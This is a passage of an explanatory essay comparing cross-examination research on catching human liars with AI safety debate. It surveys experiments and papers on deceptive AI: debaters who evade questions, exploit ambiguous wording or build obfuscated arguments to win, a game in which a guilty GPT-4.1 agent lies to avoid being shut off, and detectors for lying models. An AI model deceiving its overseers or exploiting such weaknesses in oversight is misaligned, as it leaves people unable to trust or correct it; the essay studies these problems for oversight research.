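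The simplest explanation is that pressure moves children away from whatever they said first, so those who give in become more accurate if they were lying and less accurate if they were honest. If so, the liars' improvement is not evidence that cross-examination can detect lies. And when most witnesses are honest, most of those it discredits will be honest too.

These experiments are a limited test of Wigmore's claim because the liars were young children whom an adult had asked to lie. Adults who lie in court have usually chosen to, and they have far more to lose by admitting it. They might hold on to a false story more stubbornly than an honest witness holds on to an uncertain memory. If so, a juror who trusted the steadier witness would often believe the liar. But they might also have more trouble with detailed questions about something that never happened. Experiments with children can't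 show which is more common.

### What jurors make of it

Jurors hear evasions, hesitations and implausible explanations as well as changed answers, so they might pick up signs of lying that a count of changed answers misses. Few studies have tested this by having people judge liars and truth tellers with and without cross-examination.

One that did is a doctoral thesis, Saykaly (2015), *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*. A research assistant visited 88 children aged 9 to 12 at home and played games with them, including the board game Operation with half of them. She then asked some children in each half to lie about whether they had played Operation. About a week later the children testified in a mock courtroom with a judge and two lawyers.

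The lawyer tried to increase the children's mental load, as in the cognitive approach, instead of using leading questions as in a typical cross-examination. The children had to describe the visit in reverse order, answer unexpected questions such as who had sat closest to the door, and then describe the visit again in the normal order. Eighty-eight university students each watched four of the children and judged whether each child was lying, first after the direct examination and again after the cross-examination.

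| | After direct examination | After cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Lies judged to be lies | 28% | 41% |
| Truths judged to be true | 70% | 62% |
| Overall accuracy | 49.4% | 52.3% |

The change in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, and a score of 52.3% is no better than guessing. The students caught more of the liars because they became more suspicious of everyone. They disbelieved about 29% of the children after the direct examination and about 40% after the cross-examination. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell liars from truth-tellers, was close to zero both times (−0.01 and 0.04). They did no better even though the questions were among those psychologists recommend for exposing liars.

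The same students judged each child twice, so some of the extra suspicion might have come from being asked to judge again. A comparison group that watched a second direct examination instead of the cross-examination would have shown how much. However, Saykaly notes that Talwar and colleagues had also found that adults rated children as less credible after watching their cross-examination.

Other experiments have used witnesses who were honest but mistaken. In 1979, Wells and colleagues cross-examined people who had identified the right or the wrong person after seeing a crime. Some were asked only mild, open-ended questions. Others faced an adversarial lawyer who tried to get them to contradict themselves and sometimes mentioned a false detail, such as a jacket the culprit had not worn. People who watched the adversarial version were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.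 This is perhaps the best experimental evidence that hostile questioning can help a jury, although it concerns errors of memory rather than lies.

A more recent experiment was less encouraging. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to identify him from photographs. Half picked the right man, and half were wrong because his photograph was not included. The experimenter told some witnesses in each group, "Good job! You got the guy", and told the rest nothing. Such praise is known to make mistaken witnesses sound more confident. Another 128 people each watched recordings of four witnesses and judged whether their identifications were accurate. Half of these evaluators saw only the direct examination, and half also saw the cross-examination.

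| Witnesses | Cross-examination shown? | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not praised | No | 66% | 36% | 65% |
| Not praised | Yes | 75% | 30% | 72.5% |
| Praised | No | 64% | 53% | 55.5% |
| Praised | Yes | 72% | 61% | 55.5% |

The cross-examination made no statistically significant difference. The praised witnesses faced direct questions about the praise, and by the end 92% of them had conceded that it might have affected their testimony, yet the evaluators went on believing them. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people don't realise how much damage such praise can do. If so, evaluators would not know how to weigh the admission.

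Verdicts on witnesses who had received no praise were 7.5 points more accurate with cross-examination. With 128 verdicts in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real gain. These witnesses were hardly cross-examined. The experimenter only checked that nobody had told them whether they were right, and asked again how confident they were. As Lebensfeld and Smalarz also point out, Wigmore was writing about sorting liars from truth tellers, and a sincere but mistaken witness has no invented story to expose.

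### Contradictions with documents and other witnesses

Defenders of cross-examination can reply that the experiments leave out the preparation that makes it work. A good cross-examiner rarely relies on pressure alone. She has read the witness's earlier statements, the phone records and the other witnesses' accounts, and she asks questions whose answers she already knows.

Suppose that Martin tells the jury he found the wallet on the floor of the café and left it on the counter. The prosecutor first has him confirm that he remembers his interview with the detective and that he told the truth in it. She then reads out the part where he said he had not picked up anything that wasn't his. Next she asks where on the counter he left the wallet, knowing the waitress will testify that she wiped the counter that afternoon and saw nothing there. The jurors can compare Martin's testimony with his earlier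 statement and with the waitress's account, so they do not need to read anything into his face or voice.

None of the experiments gave the cross-examiner material of this kind. Zajac and Hayne's interviewer could only say that she did not believe the child, and the lawyer in Saykaly's mock courtroom had no records to compare with the child's story. In police interviews, contradicting the evidence is a far better sign of lying than any behaviour, so cross-examination would probably help jurors more when the lawyer has evidence. The laboratory results are a strong warning about trials that rest on one person's word against another's, as trials of child sexual abuse often do because there is rarely any physical evidence.

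But prosecutors generally have to disclose their evidence before a trial, so Martin and his lawyer will have read the interview transcript and will probably know what the waitress is going to say. He has had months to find an explanation, such as that he panicked when the detective questioned him. The prosecutor has lost much of the surprise that makes SUE work. She may have more success with a friend of Martin's who gives him a false alibi and doesn't know what the other witnesses have said.

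Truthful witnesses also sometimes contradict themselves, because their accounts vary from one telling to the next. Zajac and colleagues note in their review that lawyers point out inconsistencies in children's evidence to undermine the children's credibility. A lawyer with an earlier statement to compare with the testimony can nearly always find some difference, and the jurors have to decide whether it matters.

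It is also unclear how much the questioning adds to the evidence. If the prosecutor just read the transcript aloud, jurors would learn that Martin had changed his story. Cross-examination makes him explain the change in front of them, which could expose a bad explanation or let him give a good one. Researchers could measure the difference by showing mock jurors the same testimony and documents, with and without the cross-examination, for witnesses known to be lying or telling the truth.

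Cross-examination may prevent some lies from being told in court. A person who expects hostile questions may decide not to lie under oath, and a lawyer may decide not to call a witness whose story those questions would discredit. Experiments that instruct people to lie can't measure this effect. The prospect of hostile questions may also keep honest people away. According to Zajac and colleagues, many children who have testified about sexual offences against them are so upset by the process that they say they would not report such an offence again.

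## What does AI debate assume about the difficulty of lying?

Jurors who know nothing about forensic science depend on lawyers to show them where an expert's account is weak. People who train AI systems have a similar problem, because much of the training relies on people rating a system's answers, and nobody can reliably rate an answer that is too complicated to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that a second AI system could point out the weaknesses in an answer, as a lawyer does with an expert's account.

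### The debate game

In AI debate, two systems, which can be copies of the same model, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

In an example from the paper, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, he wins. The judge relies on each system to raise the strongest objection it can find, so he doesn't have to list everything for and against Bali himself.

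AI debate assumes that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both systems will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since a liar would lose to an honest opponent.

Debate depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling it, whereas psychologists compare the difficulty of lying with that of telling the truth. A burglar can say he was at home with no effort, and a detective with footage of him in the street can refute it immediately. A man who invents a whole evening alone in the hills has to work much harder, but perhaps nobody can prove him wrong.

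Irving and colleagues use a problem about counting prime numbers to explain why refuting a false claim might be easy. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. To reach nine, she must overstate at least one of them, though she can choose which. Bob points to that half, and she has to divide it again. Eventually she is wrong about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. For a range of a million numbers, Bob would need about 20 steps.

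Irving and colleagues also proved that two perfect debaters could lead a judge who can do only quick calculations to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One person showing the same judge solutions could convince him of the answers to problems in NP, a class thought to be much smaller, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy.

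### Lying about a picture

They also built a website where people can play a version of the game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one player has to lie about which animal it is. The players can tell the judge anything, and can draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the debate, and that pixel is always genuine.

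Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Bob falsely claims that it shows a dog. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small, thin rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain the top and bottom too, and whatever he says commits him to a claim about other pixels. When they reach a pixel that he can't plausibly explain, Alice reveals it and wins.

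Letting each debater reveal only one pixel is less restrictive than it seems. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits that she is right.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the proposal, reports that the honest player usually won in the company's informal games. According to the post, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar, because "it's cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie".

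That handicap may not apply to an AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can do this easily, but a human liar may struggle to invent details that fast. Honesty would then win for a reason that might not hold when AI systems debate. The paper therefore recommends keeping such "tells" out of experiments, along with tone of voice and eye contact, for example by showing judges a finished transcript.

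In Irving and colleagues' other experiment, two computer players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its bright pixels to an image classifier, a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One player tried to get the classifier to choose the right digit, and the other, the liar, tried to get it to choose a wrong one. In some games the liar had to name its false digit in advance, while in others it could switch between wrong digits as the pixels appeared.

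| Pixels revealed | Classifier right with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change his claim | Honest player wins, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures for committed liars favor the liar, who was counted as winning if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked. Even so, having to choose a digit in advance lowered liars' win rate by 14 points with six pixels and 25 with four, because the honest player could pick pixels that counted against that digit.

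The liars lost because the image contained more pixels that fitted the true digit than the false one. Nerves and poor memory weren't factors, because a program played both sides, simulating 10,000 continuations before each move. The honest player's advantage also depended on the rule that every pixel was genuine, and on having the right kind of evidence to show. The most successful lies were that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show a dark gap where an 8 would have a line.

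### Questioning an earlier copy

Debates in words turned out to be much harder for the honest side. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably choose the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument.

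The team then made debaters break their arguments into short claims and argue about one claim at a time, as in the prime-number example. This exposed another trick, using a phrase with two meanings and switching between them. Suppose again that a dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and so has to defend the claim that there are five up to 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.) He says there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10", which is true only if 5 is counted again.

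If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, 5 and 7, but he has counted 5 twice, so the total of five doesn't follow. If "between" excludes 5, the sum is correct but there is only one prime in the range. He can say he meant to exclude 5 when the honest debater attacks the sum, and to include it when she attacks the count.

In this example, she could ask him what he means before attacking. But in the physics debates, debaters had 250 characters for an argument, and even "the iceberg" might or might not include the air inside it. Settling every meaning there could take more words than the judge has time to read.

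The team solved this by letting her question a copy of her opponent taken from the moment he made the claim. The copy has no access to anything that happened later, so its answers can't depend on whether she is about to attack the sum or the count. If it answers that "between" excludes 5, she attacks the count. If it answers that "between" includes 5, she attacks the sum. If copies give different answers, she can show the judge both. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

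The advantage is like the one a detective has when she gets Martin's account of his afternoon before telling him about the fingerprint. She has to plan for this because she can't go back and question him as he was before he heard about it, but researchers can restore an AI system to an earlier state whenever they like. Barnes and colleagues had to approximate this with human debaters, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier point when somebody changed an answer.

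They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, and they proved that in theory it lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. They thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

Another weakness is that both sides can use it. Under the team's rules, a debater could ask the same question about ten times and show the judge only one of the answers. If an honest system gives a careless answer one time in twenty, the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is about 40%. The rules told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, and to rule against anyone they catch doing so. A judge following these rules could mistake a careless answer for a lie, much as a juror might when an honest witness contradicts herself under cross-examination.

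### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination works against a debater who knows what he is hiding. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the obfuscated argument problem, in which a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a long argument where nearly every step is true. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the dishonest debater isn't hiding the error.

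They illustrate it with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. Mathematicians know that it is the product of two primes, but nobody had found them at the time. The honest debater shows that the number fails a standard test for primes, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factors. The smaller factor would have to be below the number's square root. In a slightly tidied version of the example, he picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. If she could always say which, she could keep narrowing the range until she found the factor, but finding it would take far too much calculation for any known computer.

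Asking a copy of her opponent which half contains the factor doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know either. Unlike a thief who knows he handled the wallet, it has no hidden knowledge to reveal and no reason to contradict itself.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be hard. But as far as they could tell, someone could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments looked no different from honest ones. The dishonest debater supports the false answer with a claim that has about an even chance of being true. The flaw is then either in that claim or in the step from the claim to the answer, and the opponent can't tell which. If the dishonest debater does this ten times and there is only one flaw, an opponent who has to guess each time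 has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the individual claims to favour the honest side. If an argument needs a hundred claims to be true, and the judge is 99% sure of each, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true, assuming the claims are independent.

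Cross-examination was already part of the rules when they found the problem, and they had no solution. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by checking random parts of it, either because the argument is short enough or because it would still hold with a few errors.

### Two formal replies

One reply is to make debaters write out the whole argument so that the opponent can check every step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras take this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). "Doubly efficient" means the debaters need only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

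*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the procedure for cases in which human judgements are uncertain. One debater, Alice, goes through the argument one step at a time and states a probability for each, such as an 80% chance that a person would answer yes to a certain question. A random number then settles the result of that step. Copies of both debaters contribute to the number, so neither side can control it. The other debater, Bob, can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then checks only that step, by collecting many human answers to the question. Alice loses if her probability is too far off and wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step decides the verdict.

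The amount of human judgement does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. It depends on a number K, which measures how strongly small errors along the way affect the conclusion. If K is 1, then under the formulas in Holland and colleagues' account, Alice's error can be only one part in 600 and the judge must collect about 20 million answers. Proofs often require far more than a practical version would need, so this doesn't show that the method is hopeless.

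AI debate assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that there is a complete argument that people could follow and an AI has time to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long to write, even if the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe what this would mean for software. A system that wrote a program would have to document how and why every part worked and answer every plausible criticism in advance. They propose a protocol that avoids this by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and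 the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find a mistake in his estimates, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice uses the RSA-2048 argument. Bob doesn't know which half of the range contains the factor, so he gives each of her two claims a 50% chance of being true. To win, she would have to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so her argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw in it.

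An honest prover can lose in the same way. If her argument needs a hundred claims to be true, Bob gives each one 99%, and she can't reliably show that 99% is too low, then her conclusion has the same 37% chance as before, even though every claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a program backed by a hundred tests, any sixty of which would be convincing, would be stable.

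The protocol needs the stability assumption only to ensure that honest provers win. Without it, an honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers found and corrected.

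### Does the comparison with human liars hold?

Debate deliberately provides conditions in which people have caught liars most reliably. A well-informed opponent asks the questions, as expert interviewers did in Levine's cheating experiments. The judge reads what the debaters wrote, so their facial expressions can't mislead the judge. The opponent looks for contradictions with the evidence, which expose human liars far better than their manner does.

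Irving and colleagues also note an advantage over a trial, where a lawyer must argue her client's case even if it is wrong. In a debate, both AI systems can give the same answer, so neither has to defend the wrong side. They also say that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this requirement. They suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it computes, which would make an intentional lie "trivial to discover if not to refute".

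However, much of what makes lying hard for people may not apply to an AI. The lying students in Masip's experiment struggled because they had to describe an office where they hadn't been. An AI debater has seen the same material as its opponent and can describe it in as much detail. It may also invent details quickly, and it can look back at everything it has said. A false account still has to conflict with the facts somewhere. The classifier experiment suggests that this can be enough to make lying hard, but only when the opponent can find the conflict.

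Some experiments suggest that it is harder for language models to argue for what they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater that defends a wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. Models in that study were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their earlier beliefs. But in direct comparisons, their arguments against those beliefs scored higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance, so it is difficult to blame badly made lies for the models being less persuasive.

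Refuting a lie can also be harder than it sounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models through debate, largely on mathematics, with another AI as judge. When one model had produced a flawed solution, learning to convince the judge of the correct one seemed considerably harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. If refuting a lie requires supplying the right answer as well as finding the error, it may no longer be easier than lying.

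Debate can also fail because of the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that if a liar opens with something the judge already believes, no argument may change his mind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may make good judges better and biased judges worse. In one informal debate between experts on a computer science question, the layperson judging it sided with the liar because he had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know this and so never corrected him. In the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, which in this case helped by showing the experts what he hadn't understood.

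A debater can also mislead the judge without saying anything false. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true claims to make and how to present them. In their mathematical model, a slant in each round that is too small to affect the verdict can, over many rounds, convey a good deal about a matter that isn't under debate. An opponent may point out what the other side left out, which is a possible advantage over consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that may be arguing for a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in consultancies with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

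Training could also make the debaters worse at catching lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, until one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Levine similarly argues that people are gullible because they hear mostly the truth and stop checking. Developers can sometimes prevent the cycle by having a system also debate earlier versions of its opponent, including some that still lied.

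## Can people catch a lying AI by questioning it?

Debate relies on a second AI system to expose a lie. A simpler method is for a person to question the AI directly. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, tried this with visitors to an Italian science festival, in a detective game played over three days.

### A game with two AI suspects

Each player read a short case file about an invented crime and then typed questions to two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one of the three cases, somebody had sent an offensive message from a festival's email account, and the suspects were the two chatbots that managed it. The researchers instructed the innocent agent to answer truthfully. They allowed the guilty agent to deceive the player and let it choose when to lie. They told both agents that the player would permanently shut off whichever one he judged guilty. The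 player could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's conversation.

Players finished 415 games and named the guilty agent in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Guessing would rarely produce that many correct verdicts, but the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 61%. The players' rate is higher than the usual 54% for human liars, but their task was easier because they knew that one agent was lying and the other was telling the truth, and they could compare the two. A person with the average d′ in Bond and DePaulo's pool (0.24) would pick the liar out of such a pair about 57% of the time. The players therefore seem to have been about as good at spotting a lying AI as people are at spotting a lying stranger.

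Players who asked more questions did no better. In the 163 games where players used all eight questions, they were right 56.4% of the time. But players chose when to stop, and those who noticed a giveaway may have asked fewer questions than those who had no idea, so this comparison can't settle whether questions help. The study also had no group that read the conversations without asking anything, so it doesn't show whether questioning an AI works better than watching somebody else do it.

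Accusing an agent may even have made players less accurate. In 37% of the games, the player told an agent outright that it was lying or guilty. These players were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others, a gap that would arise by luck about 6% of the time. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had often already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. Asking about the facts of the case, such as access logs, did not help either. Players who did so were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the others. Both agents knew those facts, so the player had no evidence to hold back, unlike an interviewer who uses the "strategic use of evidence" technique.

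A few players asked one agent what the other would say, and they were right 57.1% of the time. This question solves a riddle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, because both guards give the same false answer. The trick didn't work in the game because the guilty agent was free to tell the truth.

### The wording that players overlooked

Candussio and colleagues then compared the agents' 2,269 answers. The guilty agent hedged, with words such as "perhaps", in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the honest one. It also turned questions back on the player three times as often, and its answers were slightly shorter (71 words compared with 75). A statistical formula that combined these features identified the guilty agent in 75.6% of the games, 19 percentage points more than the players did.

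This again compares a formula with human judges. The researchers fitted the formula to games with known culprits, then tested it on games they had left out. Those games used the same model, instructions and three cases, whereas most players presumably had no examples to learn from. A much simpler rule, which always blames the agent that used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time, only four percentage points better than the players.

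The players might have done better if Candussio and colleagues had told them to watch for hedging and for questions in reply to questions, since informed observers of human suspects did far better than naive ones. This advice might not work with another model or in another language, because the guilty agent's style could be specific to GPT-4.1 playing a suspect in Italian.

The experiment has other limits. Its players were festival visitors with nothing at stake and unknown experience of chatbots. They did worst (46.7%) in a case where the guilty agent had to impersonate a superhero as well as lie about the facts, but the differences between the three cases could easily be due to chance. The lies were also role play, so the agent had no memory of really sending an email or stealing a password to conceal. An AI hiding something it did might answer differently.

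### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. If judges do better in debates, it is probably because the opponent exposes lies they would have missed.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human advisers as a stand-in for future AI systems in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) because they wanted skilled liars. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story he hadn't read. The advisers had the story and could show him short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. He could question them in every round and stop whenever he liked, but each extra round lowered his score slightly.

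Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the evidence that would have settled the question. A dishonest consultant could leave out a key passage, but in a debate the opponent could quote it. Even so, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had overlooked important evidence or failed to use it. In a quarter of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

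When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were about as accurate with debate (78%) as with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was a poor liar, and an opponent has little to add when lies are easy to spot. Judges who questioned it alone were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. The experiment was imperfectly controlled, because the researchers added the consultancies and the AI advisers months after the first debates, and the participants changed over that time.

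*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a more convincing AI. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions about stories of the same kind. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time.

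Khan and colleagues found much the same causes of error. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When a consultant offers no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

All these results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a different version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Interviewers have a similar problem when they have no evidence to check a human suspect's answers against.

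### Claims about the real world

More recent experiments have used real scientific claims, on which people may already have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged claims as true or false before and after a session with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Participants could ask questions in both debates and consultancies, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each.

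Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could be due to chance. Judges in debates also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right, although both groups were overconfident.

Judges in the consultancies tended to trust the consultant, even though they could question him. In the published figures, they gave the right answer 84% of the time when he defended it, but only 37% of the time when he defended the wrong one.

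The comparison also depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time, a condition that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states in its summary of earlier experiments. If an AI gave the right answer 95% of the time and judges treated it as they treated Rahman and colleagues' consultants, the judges would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for debate. But they would still accept 63% of the AI's wrong answers, whereas judges in a debate would be wrong only 30% of the time. Consultancy gives more correct verdicts than debate once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, so it looks best when the AI rarely lies, but it would do the most damage if the AI started to lie often.

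Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five conditions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. For example, someone who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed might judge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. The debaters had no hidden text or certified quotations to draw on. Each person judged a single question before and after reading a debate in which each side had three short turns.

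Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started unusually low, and a group that starts below 50% by bad luck will tend to improve anyway. The percentages fit groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the final nine-point gap between them could easily be chance. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other judges, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. The average gain across the three debate groups was about ten points.

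| Experiment | Adviser | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

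Except in the experiment with GPT-4, judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Their accuracy itself varied much more between experiments. They were right more than 80% of the time when they could rely on genuine quotations from a story, but only 58% of the time in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where they had just the debaters' arguments.

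Combining several judges' verdicts also works much better when there are quotations. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on each debate, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted voting reached 65.3%. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate didn't improve accuracy in that experiment, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

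### Do the judge's own questions help?

In most of these experiments, judges could ask questions in both debates and consultancies, so comparing the two measures the effect of having an opponent more than the effect of questioning. Only Khan and colleagues' experiment varied the judge's role in debates. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could comment or question the debaters after each round. The two groups were equally accurate.

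Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because judges who ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever puzzles them. The opponent has read the story, unlike the judge, and can point to the passage the liar is avoiding, so perhaps the opponent had already raised most of what a judge would ask. The judges may also have asked poor questions, as untrained interviewers of human suspects often do.

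Questions might matter more in consultancy, where nobody else can challenge the adviser. Khan and colleagues didn't test this with people. Every consultant their human judges saw faced questions from either the judge or GPT-4 Turbo. They found that AI judges became more accurate when consultancies ran for more rounds. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive, but so did those arguing for the right one. Longer sessions also contain more quotations, so the questions may not have caused these changes.

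In a debate, an opponent presents the case for the other answer and attacks the first adviser's arguments. Researchers who trained models to debate separated these two effects with a control called double consultancy, in which the judge sees a separate case for each answer but no rebuttals. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest control they tried. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from the judge seeing both sides. If so, the gap between debate and consultancy overstates the evidence that rebuttals expose lies.

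A direct test would assign some people to question a single AI that might be lying and others to only read its argument for the same answer. If the probing effect found in human conversation also occurs with AI, the people who ask questions could be more confident in the AI's answer without being better at telling whether it is true.

### Letting a program ask the questions

A program can use questions that would make no sense to a person. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that follows a suspicious answer with a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to that answer. Some are about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some are about simple facts, and some have no proper answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. The program asks each question separately, restarting the conversation each time from just after the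 suspected lie. A formula then estimates from the answers whether the model lied.

The detector relies on the model behaving differently after a lie, so it doesn't need the truth about what the model said. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had just lied was useless, because it never admitted lying.

Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the same model answered the question correctly under ordinary conditions, which excludes honest mistakes. They fitted the formula to answers GPT-3.5 gave when told to lie or to be honest, and measured performance by the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

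| Type of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3, trained on examples of lying (four versions) | 0.94 to 1.00 |
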